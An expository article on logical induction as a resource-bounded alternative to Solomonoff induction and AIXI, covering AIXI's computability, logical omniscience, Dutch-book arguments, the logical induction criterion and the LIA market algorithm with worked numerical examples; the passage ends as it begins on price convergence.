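# Logical induction as an alternative to Solomonoff induction and AIXI

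## What Solomonoff induction and AIXI take for granted

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it has neither proved nor refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the theory. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff had described a way to predict any sequence of data that comes from a computable source. In 2000, Marcus Hutter built on it to create AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. Both Solomonoff induction and AIXI assume that the reasoner can get the result of any computation without using time or memory. Logical induction drops that assumption, and researchers disagree about whether it replaces the two older theories as an ideal of reasoning or only fills a gap in them.

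*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the older ideal, AIXI, as the formal upper bound on intelligence, measured by an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight given to simpler ones.

### Predicting with every program at once

Suppose that someone has seen a string of bits x and wants to know what comes next. Solomonoff's answer uses every possible explanation of x together. Take a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips as its program. The probability that its output begins with x is

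$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,x \sqsubseteq U(p)} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here p ranges over the programs whose output starts with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. Coin flips produce a given 10-bit program about once in a thousand tries and a given 20-bit program about once in a million, so short programs dominate the sum.

One can also write M as a weighted mixture of predictors:

$$M(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

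Each predictor ν assigns a probability to every string and has a positive weight $w_\nu$, often $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν. The mixture includes every predictor that is "lower semicomputable", which means that for each string x, a computer can print increasing estimates that converge to ν(x), without indicating how close they are.

Given the data x, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). This prediction reflects ordinary Bayesian updating of the weights in the mixture. After x, the predictor ν has weight $w_\nu\nu(x)/M(x)$, so a predictor that gave x a low probability loses weight relative to one that gave it a high probability.

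Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities M assigns to x0 and x1 can add up to less than the probability it assigns to x. Functions that allow this shortfall are called semimeasures, and M is the universal semimeasure. On data from any computable source, M's predictions converge to the right ones, and it makes few more errors than a predictor that knew the source from the start.

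### AIXI's rule for choosing actions

AIXI puts a predictor of this kind to work inside an agent. At each time step t the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. An environment ν is now a predictor that takes the agent's actions as input and returns probabilities for percepts. The mixture of all such environments, again with positive weights, is ξ. For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, the rule is

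$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\mid e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The last factor is the probability of the percepts up to step m, given the percepts so far ($e_{<t}$) and the actions $a_{1:m}$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs. The bracketed term is the reward still to come. Each sum averages over what the agent might perceive, each "max" selects the best action at that point, and "arg max" gives the action that achieves the maximum.

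The formula is easiest to read from right to left. With two steps, two actions and two percepts, there are sixteen possible futures. For each possible first action and percept, AIXI averages the total reward over the last percepts and keeps the better last action. Then it averages those results over the first percepts and keeps the better first action. Because the choice of the second action sits inside the sum over the first percept, the second action can depend on that percept. This is why AIXI will give up some reward now for information that leads to more reward later. A version for an endless lifetime multiplies rewards by a factor that shrinks over time.

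The weights depend on the choice of universal machine. A bad choice does little harm to prediction but can do more harm to an agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that AIXI with a badly chosen prior never converges to optimal behaviour.

### Three separate idealizations

Critics who call AIXI unrealistic often conflate three issues: unlimited computation, dualism (the separation of the agent from its environment), and the gap in computational power between the agent and the environments it considers.

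The most obvious assumption is unlimited computation. AIXI's formula requires the exact value of ξ, an infinite sum over environments, at every leaf of the tree of possible futures. No time passes in the agent's world while it computes this, so it loses no reward by thinking.

Dualism is the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. The double bar notation builds in this assumption. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an environment in this framework is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. Actions come from outside the environment, and nothing in the formula connects their source with any object in it. This is why critics imagine AIXI dropping an anvil on its own hardware with no idea of what will happen.

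A short proof shows this gap in power. Suppose that some program computed AIXI's choices. Then there would be a computable environment that runs this program alongside the agent, gives reward 0 as long as the agent's actions match the program's output, and gives reward 1 at every step after the first mismatch. Because this environment is computable, it has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. AIXI's actions always match the program's output, so it never receives any reward. Eventually it predicts this correctly, and its expected value falls below w. But the value it assigns to deviating must be at least w, because this environment alone contributes that much. The best available value would then be both below w and at least w, which is a contradiction. Leike and Hutter conclude that no AIXI is computable, whatever the universal machine.

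AIXI considers only computable environments, but its own choices are not computable. It therefore cannot consider a world in which it observes the choices of a second AIXI.

A system can drop one of these idealizations and keep another. An ordinary chess program has limited time to search, but it is as dualist as AIXI because its model of the game includes only the pieces and squares, not the computer it runs on. Reflective oracles remove the gap in power by letting idealized agents reason about one another as equals, but they still assume unlimited computation. Logical induction is meant to remove that assumption.

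### How far from computable

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others, and Leike and Hutter measured how uncomputable Solomonoff induction and AIXI are. They used the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how many layers of an imaginary device for solving the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) a computer would need. Limit-computable problems are just above the computable ones. For these, a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled. The halting problem is itself limit-computable, because a program can guess that the given program never stops and change the guess if it does.

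| Object | Level | Can an ordinary computer close in on it? |
|---|---|---|
| M(x) | lower semicomputable (Σ₁) | Yes, from below |
| M's prediction of the next symbol | limit computable (Δ₂) | Yes |
| AIXI, endless lifetime, Hutter's definition | at most Δ₄, at least as hard as Π₂ | No |
| The same, within ε of the best value | at most Δ₃, at least as hard as Π₂ | No |
| Within ε of the best value, with a revised definition of value | limit computable (Δ₂) | Yes |

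The lower bounds for AIXI hold for particular universal machines. Two features of AIXI place it higher in the hierarchy. First, two actions can have exactly the same value, and no finite run of improving estimates will establish that they do. An agent that settles for coming within some small ε of the best value avoids this problem. Second, Hutter's definition of value over an endless lifetime counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Leike and Hutter describe an environment where one action gives reward 1, after which the environment ends, while another gives a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent that knew this environment and used Hutter's definition would take the tiny reward. Counting every reward received, whether or not the future continues, fixes this.

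The two changes together make the agent limit-computable. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) described AIXI as "only limit-computable", which is true of the repaired approximation but not of AIXI as first defined. Leike and Hutter consider limit computability the minimum requirement for an ideal, because practical research cannot work toward an ideal that no computer can approach.

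### In what sense AIXI is logically omniscient

Logical omniscience means knowing every logical consequence of what one knows, including the output of every computation, without using any time or memory to work it out. AIXI is logically omniscient because its mixture ξ is calculated from the finished results of running every environment program, however long each run takes. This is true even though ξ assigns probabilities only to sequences of percepts, and not to sentences such as Goldbach's conjecture.

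Suppose that at step t an agent names a digit from 0 to 9, gets reward 1 if it matches the digit at position $10^t$ in the decimal expansion of π, and is then shown the true digit. A short program generates this environment, so after a modest number of steps nearly all the weight in ξ lies on programs that follow the rule. At step 100, when the position is $10^{100}$, a person equally sure of the rule would still give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10, which Garrabrant and colleagues regard as the reasonable answer for anyone without a shortcut to the digits. AIXI gives the true digit a probability close to 1 and names it, because it can be uncertain about which program it faces but not about what a given program will print.

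The same holds for computations that never finish. Suppose an environment stops producing percepts until it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It adds to the probability of a further percept if such a number exists, and adds nothing if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The exact value of ξ therefore depends on whether the conjecture is true, although the conjecture appears nowhere in ξ.

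### The same trouble in ordinary probability theory

Standard probability theory does apply to sentences, where the difficulty is easy to see. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see. Or they might know everything about the machine, including that it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and still be unsure because they have not done the calculation. They would have to observe the coin toss to learn its result, but they could work out the digit by thinking alone. Logical uncertainty is this second kind of uncertainty, about facts that follow from what one already knows.

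The axioms of probability do not allow uncertainty about provable statements. They require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement of arithmetic implies it, including "1+1=2". A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the claim that it is not. The probability that the digit is a 7 must therefore be 1 or 0, which rules out the sensible-looking answer of 10%.

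The statistician Leonard Savage considered this an embarrassment in practice. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) discusses Savage's example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

The axioms are strict, but their defenders have an argument for that strictness, and the criterion for logical induction grew out of it. The argument treats a person's probability for a claim as a price: someone who gives a claim 60% will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. Suppose this person gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. A bookie sells them both tickets for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees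 a loss is called a Dutch book. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that anyone whose prices violate the axioms can be made to lose money no matter what happens.

De Finetti's version counts a loss as sure if it happens in every logically possible case, so only a logically omniscient person is safe from one. Suppose someone prices the ticket on "the 87,653rd digit is a 7" at 10 cents. If the digit is a 7, a bookie who has computed it can buy the ticket and gain 90 cents in every possible case, because the digit could not be anything else. If it is not a 7, the bookie can sell the ticket and keep the 10 cents in every possible case. The bookie needs no inside information about the world. As the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), logical and mathematical skill is enough.

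I. J. Good had seen the difficulty by 1950. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) called a body of beliefs reasonable if reasoning from it leads to no contradiction, and he proposed treating beliefs as reasonable until someone finds a contradiction. This standard at least allows for the time it takes to find one. Hacking went further by requiring that the bookie know no more than the bettor about either logic or facts. In his version, the bettor may know p and know that p implies q without having inferred q.

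Eells objected that this excuses too much. If the bettor has not noticed an inconsistency in their own prices, then no bookie Hacking allows has noticed it either, so being rational only requires not knowing that one is incoherent. Demanding omniscience about only a limited part of logic, such as the logic of "and", "or" and "not", does not help either. People would have to recognise extremely long true formulas, but not a triviality like "everything that is F is F", which falls outside that part of logic.

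The history of science gave Eells a reason to care about logical omniscience. Astronomers knew of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, yet it counted in favour of his theory. An omniscient Bayesian could not treat it as support, because a fact that already has probability 1 cannot raise the probability of anything. People had learned that the theory accounts for the anomaly, which is a discovery about logic that an omniscient reasoner would already have made.

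He suggested drawing the line by complexity, so that a rational person must see the simple logical facts but may miss the hard ones. He did not say how to measure complexity. Others had suggested that a reasoner respect an implication only once someone has proved it, but as Garrabrant and colleagues observe, this does not settle what to believe before then. They keep the bookie but limit how long it can compute.

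## The logical induction criterion and an algorithm that meets it

The logical induction criterion limits how long de Finetti's bookie can compute. It also allows the reasoner some losses, because the reasoner fails only if the bookie can win an unlimited amount while never risking more than some fixed sum. Garrabrant and colleagues state the criterion as a condition on a market in which every mathematical sentence has a share price, and they give an algorithm that meets it.

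### Prices, theorems and worlds

A *pricing* gives each sentence of a formal language a rational number between 0 and 1. The language could be that of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A *market* is a computable sequence of pricings $P_1, P_2, \ldots$, one for each day. The number $P_n(\varphi)$ is the price on day n of a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence φ is true and nothing if φ is false. As with de Finetti's tickets, the price represents the reasoner's probability for the sentence.

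Indexing beliefs by day separates what a reasoner believes from what it could work out. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sentence "1+1+…+1 is even", written with a long row of ones. A reader knows how to settle it but still has to count the ones. The researchers picture the reasoner filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Only the entries in the column for day n count as its beliefs on that day.

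The reasoner receives theorems over time from a *deductive process*, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq \cdots$. In the paper's standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A deductive process can also be pictured as a public database to which mathematicians add machine-checked proofs. The process is slow, and a good reasoner should assign high probabilities to theorems well before they appear in it.

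The theory uses *worlds* to value shares in unproved sentences. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is *propositionally consistent* if it follows the rules for "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives, so that "φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ both are. The worlds that are plausible on day n are the propositionally consistent ones in which every sentence in $D_n$ is true, and $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ is the set of these worlds.

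Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. For example, some plausible world makes "1+1=2" false until that sentence appears in the deductive process or follows from what has appeared by the rules for the connectives. Those rules alone cannot settle it because it contains no connectives. They also treat a claim that some number has a given property as a single unit. This leniency keeps the definition usable. No program can decide in general whether a set of truth values is consistent with all of arithmetic, but a truth table can check finitely many truth values against the finite list $D_n$. The list rules out more worlds as it grows, and if the process is complete for a theory, the worlds that are never ruled out are exactly those consistent with the theory.

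Eells objected to theories that require people to be omniscient about the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The criterion uses this logic to value a trader's holdings but does not require the prices on any given day to obey it, so a market may price φ and "not not φ" differently for a while.

### What a trader does

A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies $T_1, T_2, \ldots$, one for each day. A strategy names finitely many sentences and gives, for each, a formula for the number of shares to buy. The formula can use any prices up to and including that day's. A negative number means selling: the seller receives the price now and owes a dollar if the sentence is true. In symbols,

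$$T_n = \xi_1\,(\varphi_1 - \varphi_1^{*n}) + \cdots + \xi_k\,(\varphi_k - \varphi_k^{*n})$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the formula for the number of shares in $\varphi_i$, and $\varphi_i^{*n}$ is the price of $\varphi_i$ on day n. Each bracket represents one share bought at that price. Every trade is worth zero at the day's prices, so a trader can profit only if the shares turn out to be worth more or less than they cost.

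One of the paper's examples is a trader who knows some arithmetic and doubts that the market should be so confident of Goldbach's conjecture.

| Sentence | Price | Trade | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares | pays 3.60 dollars |
| 1+1≠2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares | receives 0.15 dollars |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 share | receives 0.98 dollars |

The trader pays 2.47 dollars overall. Suppose the deductive process has already listed "1+1=2" but has settled nothing about Goldbach's conjecture. In every plausible world, the four shares are worth 4 dollars and the three shares sold cost the trader nothing further. If Goldbach's conjecture is true in a world, the trader also owes a dollar there and is 53 cents ahead. If it is false, the trader is 1.53 dollars ahead. These two figures are the trader's *plausible net worth*. In general, for a world W that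 is plausible on day n, it is

$$W\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i\Big)$$

which means adding up all the cash and shares from every trade so far, and counting each share as 1 if its sentence is true in W and 0 otherwise.

Some strategies make a profit without predicting which sentences are true. Another of the paper's traders compares the price of φ with that of "not not φ" on day 5. If φ is cheaper by an amount δ, the trader buys δ shares in φ and sells δ shares in "not not φ". The two sentences have the same truth value in every propositionally consistent world, so the payouts cancel out and the trader keeps a profit of δ² whether or not φ is true. For example, a gap of 10 cents earns the trader one cent.

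### Exploitation

A trader *exploits* a market, relative to a deductive process, if the set of all its plausible net worths

$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \Big\}$$

is bounded below but not bounded above. In other words, its losses have a floor that holds on every day and in every world plausible on that day, while its gains have no ceiling.

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share of that sentence every day, and the sentence first appears in the deductive process on day 10. By the end of day 9, the trader has spent 4.50 dollars on nine shares, which are worthless in the worst plausible world. From day 10 onwards, the sentence is true in every plausible world. After n days, the trader holds shares worth n dollars and has paid half that, so its net worth is n/2 dollars. The trader exploits the market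 because its net worth keeps growing, while its loss in any plausible world never exceeds 4.50 dollars.

It would be natural to suppose that a trader has to buy something provable in order to win. The second example shows otherwise. Let φ and ψ be sentences such that arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but does not prove either one alone. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten shares in ψ at 30 cents, for a total of 5 dollars. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible world:

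| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Only φ is true | 10 dollars | 5 dollars |
| Only ψ is true | 10 dollars | 5 dollars |
| Both are true | 20 dollars | 15 dollars |

The trader is ahead by at least 5 dollars, although the deductive process will never list either sentence. If the prices stay the same and the trader repeats the purchase every day, its gains grow without bound, so it exploits the market. If the definition counted only money paid out on proved sentences, this trader would not count as exploiting the market, and the prices could stay inconsistent forever.

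To exploit the market, a trader must have bounded possible losses as well as unbounded possible gains. Suppose the price of a sentence keeps swinging between low and high. A trader buys 10 shares when the price is low and sells them when it is high, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on. It profits each time, but it risks more in each round than in the last. Because its possible losses are unbounded, it does not exploit the market. A trader that bought and sold at the same times but never held more than one share would exploit it.

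A trader whose winnings stay finite has not exploited the market either. A market could price "1+1=2" at 50 cents for a million days, lose half a million dollars to the trader in the first example, and then raise the price to a dollar for good.

### The criterion, and why traders have limited time

The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, relative to the given deductive process. A market that satisfies it is a *logical inductor*. A trader is efficiently computable if some program can output its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. For example, a program that runs in n² steps takes 100 steps on day 10 and a million on day 1,000.

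The paper's main theorem is that for every deductive process there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion. So there is a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms of set theory, and any other theory whose axioms a program can list.

The time limit applies to writing the strategy, not to carrying it out. A trader can write "buy one share of φ for every cent that today's price is below 70 cents" without computing today's price, which may take the market far longer than the trader's time limit.

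If traders had no time limit, no computable market could meet the criterion, at least for a theory that can describe computer programs. A trader could run the market, which is itself a program, to learn the day's prices in advance, then bet on a sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents. The trader would buy if the price would be below 50 cents and sell otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents either way. By waiting for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, it would never have more than 50 cents at risk. The criterion is achievable only because the market can compute for longer than the traders can.

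The choice of polynomial time is mostly a matter of convenience. Two polynomial-time programs run one after the other still take polynomial time, so proofs can build complicated traders out of simple ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account by the same authors, calls the choice "not crucial to the definition". The same method would build a market with a stricter limit on traders, such as n² steps. That market would have fewer patterns to learn and could run faster, but it would also be what the 2016 paper calls "dumber".

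### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

The algorithm sets each day's prices based on how traders would respond to them. Because the prices and the trades depend on each other, there may be no solution without some restriction.

Suppose a trader buys one share in φ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. When it buys, it gains more than 50 cents in worlds where φ is true, and when it sells, it gains at least 50 cents in worlds where φ is false. The market therefore cannot set a price that prevents the trader from gaining at least 50 cents in some world.

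The jump at 50 cents causes the problem. Suppose instead that the trader buys a full share below 48 cents, buys less as the price rises, does nothing at 50 cents, and then sells more as the price rises further, reaching a full share sold at 52 cents. Any continuous strategy for a single sentence that buys at one price and sells at another must do nothing at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity requirement as a limit on how precisely a trader can read prices, since a small enough change in price barely changes its trade.

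To guarantee continuity, the paper lets traders build their formulas only out of prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and the expression 1/max(1, x), a form of division that never divides by anything close to zero. An example is

$$\max(0,\ \varphi^{*6} - \psi^{*7})$$

which compares the price of φ on day 6 with the price of ψ on day 7. If those prices are 50 cents and 20 cents, the formula gives 0.3 shares. If φ was the cheaper one, it gives none.

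The paper describes the exact list of operations as somewhat arbitrary. The formulas have to be continuous, short enough to write down in polynomial time, and flexible enough to pick out many kinds of mispricing. Forbidding jumps restricts traders very little, because a trader can make the slope around its threshold arbitrarily steep. The paper also suggests alternatives that would avoid the circularity. For instance, instead of prices, traders might see only random truth values drawn with the probabilities that the prices represent.

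### MarketMaker: prices that one trader cannot beat

The algorithm, LIA, has three parts. The first, MarketMaker, takes a single strategy for day n, together with all earlier prices, and finds prices for day n at which that strategy can gain at most a tiny amount in any world.

A strategy mentions only finitely many sentences, say k of them. MarketMaker gives every other sentence a price of 0, so it has to choose only k numbers between 0 and 1. All the possible choices together form a k-dimensional cube. The proof that a good choice exists uses a rule for adjusting prices. For a list of prices V, the adjusted price of φ is

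$$\mathrm{fix}(V)(\varphi) = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\varphi) + T_n(V)[\varphi])\big)$$

where $T_n(V)[\varphi]$ is the number of shares in φ that the strategy would buy at prices V. The rule adds this number to the price, then moves the result back to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. Adding shares to dollars is odd, as the authors admit, but it pushes prices in the right direction: up if the strategy would buy, and down if it would sell.

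Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The adjustment rule is continuous because the trades are. There is therefore a list of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, one of three things holds for each sentence:

- The strategy neither buys nor sells shares in it.
- The strategy buys shares and the price is already 1 dollar, since otherwise the rule would have raised it.
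- The strategy sells shares and the price is already 0, since otherwise the rule would have lowered it.

No one can profit by paying a dollar for something worth at most a dollar, or by giving away something whose value is never negative. So at these prices, the strategy makes no profit in any world.

Brouwer's theorem does not give a way to find this point, and the point's coordinates may not be rational. MarketMaker therefore searches for a close approximation by brute force. It tries lists of rational prices one by one, computes how much the strategy would gain under every assignment of true and false to the k sentences, and stops at the first list for which the gain is never more than $2^{-n}$ dollars. The search must end because the gain varies continuously with the prices, so any rational prices close enough to the fixed point will pass.

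A trader can then gain at most half a dollar on day 1, a quarter on day 2, an eighth on day 3, and so on, so its total gain stays below one dollar however long it trades. A trader therefore cannot exploit prices that MarketMaker has set specifically against it.

### A price for two traders

MarketMaker can also deal with several traders at once if someone first adds their strategies together. Suppose there is one sentence and its price is p. One trader demands 2(0.8 − p) shares, and another demands 0.3 − p. The first buys below 80 cents and sells above it, and the second does the same around 30 cents. For any given gap between the price and its own figure, the first trades twice as much. Their combined demand is

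$$2(0.8 - p) + (0.3 - p) = 1.9 - 3p$$

This is zero when p = 1.9/3, or about 0.633. At that price, the first trader buys a third of a share and the second sells a third of a share. Whether or not the sentence is true, one trader's gain is the other's loss, and the market neither gains nor loses. One can also write the price as

$$p = \frac{2 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.3}{2 + 1}$$

which is an average of the two traders' opinions, 80% and 30%, weighted by their stakes.

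In this example, MarketMaker can use an approximate price. On day 5, it accepts any price at which the two traders together could gain no more than about 3.1 cents. At 60 cents, they would buy a tenth of a share and gain 4 cents if the sentence was true, so MarketMaker rejects this price. At 63 cents, they would buy a hundredth of a share and gain at most 0.37 cents, so it accepts. By day 10, the limit is about 0.1 cents, so MarketMaker rejects 63 cents but accepts 63.3 cents.

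The same example shows why MarketMaker searches for a price instead of applying the adjustment rule repeatedly. Here, the rule replaces the price p with 1.9 − 2p, cut off at 0 and 1. Starting from 60 cents, the price goes to 70 cents, then 50, 90 and 10, and then alternates forever between one dollar and zero.

### Budgeter: a limit on losses

Since MarketMaker can handle any one trader, LIA needs to combine all the efficiently computable traders into one. Simply adding them up does not work. If one trader gains a dollar every day and another loses a dollar every day, their sum always breaks even, so MarketMaker does not need to change its prices, and the first trader goes on exploiting the market.

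Budgeter prevents this by limiting how much each trader can lose. It takes a trader and an allowance of b dollars, and it produces a modified trader whose plausible net worth never falls below −b. If the original trader's plausible net worth has already fallen to −b or lower on some earlier day, the modified trader stops trading permanently. Otherwise, Budgeter multiplies the day's trade by

$$\min_{W \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n)} \frac{1}{\max\left(1,\ \dfrac{-W(T_n)}{b + W\big(\sum_{i<n} T_i\big)}\right)}$$

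The denominator of the inner fraction is the money the trader has left in world W, including its allowance, and the numerator is what it would lose in W on today's trade. If the trader can afford the trade in every plausible world, the whole expression equals 1 and the trade goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, Budgeter shrinks the trade until the trader can afford it.

For example, suppose a trader has an allowance of 1 dollar and wants to buy a share in an unproved sentence every day at 60 cents. On day 2, it has 40 cents left in the worst world, so Budgeter lets it buy two thirds of a share that day and nothing after that.

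A good trader may also need a large allowance. The trader that buys "1+1=2" at 50 cents is down by 4.50 dollars in the worst plausible world just before the theorem appears on day 10. If its allowance is 4 dollars or less, Budgeter stops it before then, and it never profits from the proof. If the allowance is 5 dollars or more, Budgeter never interferes. Every trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so a large enough allowance lets it trade without interference.

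Budgeter also brings theorems into the algorithm. MarketMaker does not use the deductive process, because it guards against traders' gains in every world, including impossible ones. Budgeter counts only worlds that are still plausible. When the deductive process lists a sentence, Budgeter stops counting the worlds in which that sentence is false. Traders who bought shares in the sentence can then count each share as worth a dollar and use that money for further trades. Traders who sold shares in it now owe a dollar per share in every plausible world, so they have less left to bet with. As a result, traders who anticipated the theorem have more influence on later prices than those who bet against it.

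### TradingFirm: all the traders in one

TradingFirm adds the budgeted traders together. This requires a list of all efficiently computable traders, but no program can reliably determine whether another program runs in polynomial time. The paper therefore lists pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, TradingFirm runs a listed program for only as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, that pair makes no trade. The list therefore contains every efficiently computable trader and nothing else.

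The trader in place k joins on day k. No single allowance would suit every trader, so TradingFirm includes a copy of each trader with each whole-dollar allowance:

$$\mathrm{TradingFirm}_n = \sum_{k\le n}\ \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\; \mathrm{Budgeter}_n(b,\ \text{trader } k)$$

On day 3, for example, TradingFirm combines the first three traders. The copy of the first trader with an allowance of 1 dollar has weight 1/4, and the copy of the third trader with an allowance of 2 dollars has weight 1/32. The sum over allowances has infinitely many terms, but on any day a program can compute an amount larger than any of these traders could have lost so far. All copies of a trader with allowances above that amount are identical, so TradingFirm can replace them with a single term.

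The weights also limit the firm's losses. A copy with an allowance of b dollars can lose at most b dollars, so the most the firm as a whole can lose is

$$\sum_{k\ge 1}\sum_{b\ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2 \text{ dollars}$$

### Why no trader can exploit LIA

On each day, LIA sets its prices by running MarketMaker against TradingFirm:

$$\mathrm{LIA}_n = \mathrm{MarketMaker}_n\big(\mathrm{TradingFirm}_n(\mathrm{LIA}_{\le n-1}),\ \mathrm{LIA}_{\le n-1}\big)$$

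TradingFirm uses the prices up to day n−1 to compute its combined strategy for day n, which is a formula with the new prices as unknowns. MarketMaker finds values for those unknowns at which the combined strategy can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. These values are LIA's beliefs for day n. The next day, TradingFirm adds one more trader and the process repeats.

Now suppose that some efficiently computable trader, in place k on the list, exploits these prices. It joins late, but missing its first k−1 days changes its net worth by only a finite amount, so it still exploits them. For some allowance b, Budgeter leaves it alone. TradingFirm holds a copy of it with this allowance at weight $2^{-k-b}$, and everything else in the firm loses at most 2 dollars. In every plausible world, therefore,

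$$\text{firm's net worth} \ \ge\ 2^{-k-b} \times (\text{copy's net worth}) - 2$$

The copy's net worth grows without limit, so the firm's must too. But this contradicts MarketMaker's guarantee that the firm's net worth stays below 1 dollar, so no trader on the list exploits LIA. Since the list contains every efficiently computable trader, LIA is a logical inductor.

The inequality also bounds what each copy can win. Since the firm's net worth is always below 1 dollar, the copy's must be below $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars. For the tenth trader with an allowance of 5 dollars, this is 98,304 dollars. The bound doubles with each place down the list, but it is always finite, which is all the criterion requires.

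### Traders and Solomonoff's programs

Solomonoff's mixture and LIA both combine infinitely many simple programs into one set of probabilities, and both give more influence to the programs that do well. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty. The two-trader price averages the traders' estimates, weighted by stake, much as Solomonoff's mixture averages its predictors by weight.

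If the traders choose their bets in a particular way, the stakes even change as Bayesian weights do. The Kelly rule is a formula for betting so that one's money grows as fast as possible in the long run. A trader who follows it, has w dollars and believes the sentence with probability q will demand

$$\frac{w\,(q - p)}{p\,(1 - p)}$$

shares at price p. Suppose the first trader has 2 dollars and believes the sentence with probability 80%, while the second has 1 dollar and believes it with probability 30%. These are the demands from the earlier example, each divided by p(1 − p), so they still sum to zero at 63.3 cents. If the sentence turns out to be true, the first trader ends up with 2 × 0.8/0.633, or 2.53 dollars, and the second with 0.47 dollars. The first trader's share of the money has gone from 67% to 84%. Bayes' rule gives exactly the same result for a hypothesis that starts with probability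 2/3 and gives the observed event 80%, when its only rival gives it 30%. Garrabrant and colleagues note the similarity between their method and a learning algorithm that Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock built from prediction markets in 2012, in work on the learning performance of markets with Kelly bettors.

LIA does not require its traders to bet like this, and the weights $2^{-k-b}$ never change. A successful trader gains influence by making larger trades, which Budgeter permits as the trader's worst plausible net worth rises. Prices in LIA are whatever MarketMaker's search finds first, rather than the result of a simple updating formula. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that how their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

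The starting weights also differ. Solomonoff gives a program of 10 bits a weight of about $2^{-10}$. LIA bases a trader's weight on its place in the list. If the list ran through programs in order of length, a 10-bit program would come around the thousandth place and start with a weight of roughly $2^{-1000}$. The proof also works with other weights, as long as every copy has a positive weight, a program can compute the weights, and the firm's total possible loss is finite.

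The deeper difference is that each predictor in Solomonoff's mixture has to assign probabilities to the data and gains weight only by predicting well, whereas a trader does not have to predict anything. It can profit by correcting one kind of mistake in the prices that all the traders have produced together. If shares in φ and "not φ" together cost less than a dollar, a trader can buy both and make a sure profit, whatever φ means. It keeps buying until the two prices add up to a dollar. LIA has then learned a fact about "not", although no trader had to use that fact to make predictions about the world. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons that their method works, because many traders that each track one simple pattern can together produce prices that fit all of those patterns.

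## What a logical inductor comes to believe about mathematics

Garrabrant and colleagues derive the properties of logical inductors from one kind of argument. If a polynomial-time program can detect a pattern in mathematics that a market's prices persistently fail to reflect, a trader can use the pattern to make money repeatedly. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its prices must come to reflect the pattern. In the paper's proof sketches, these traders switch abruptly between buying and selling, which the rules forbid. The full proofs replace each switch with a steep but continuous change.

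### Prices settle and become consistent

The price of every sentence φ converges to a limit:

$$P_\infty(\varphi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} P_n(\varphi)$$

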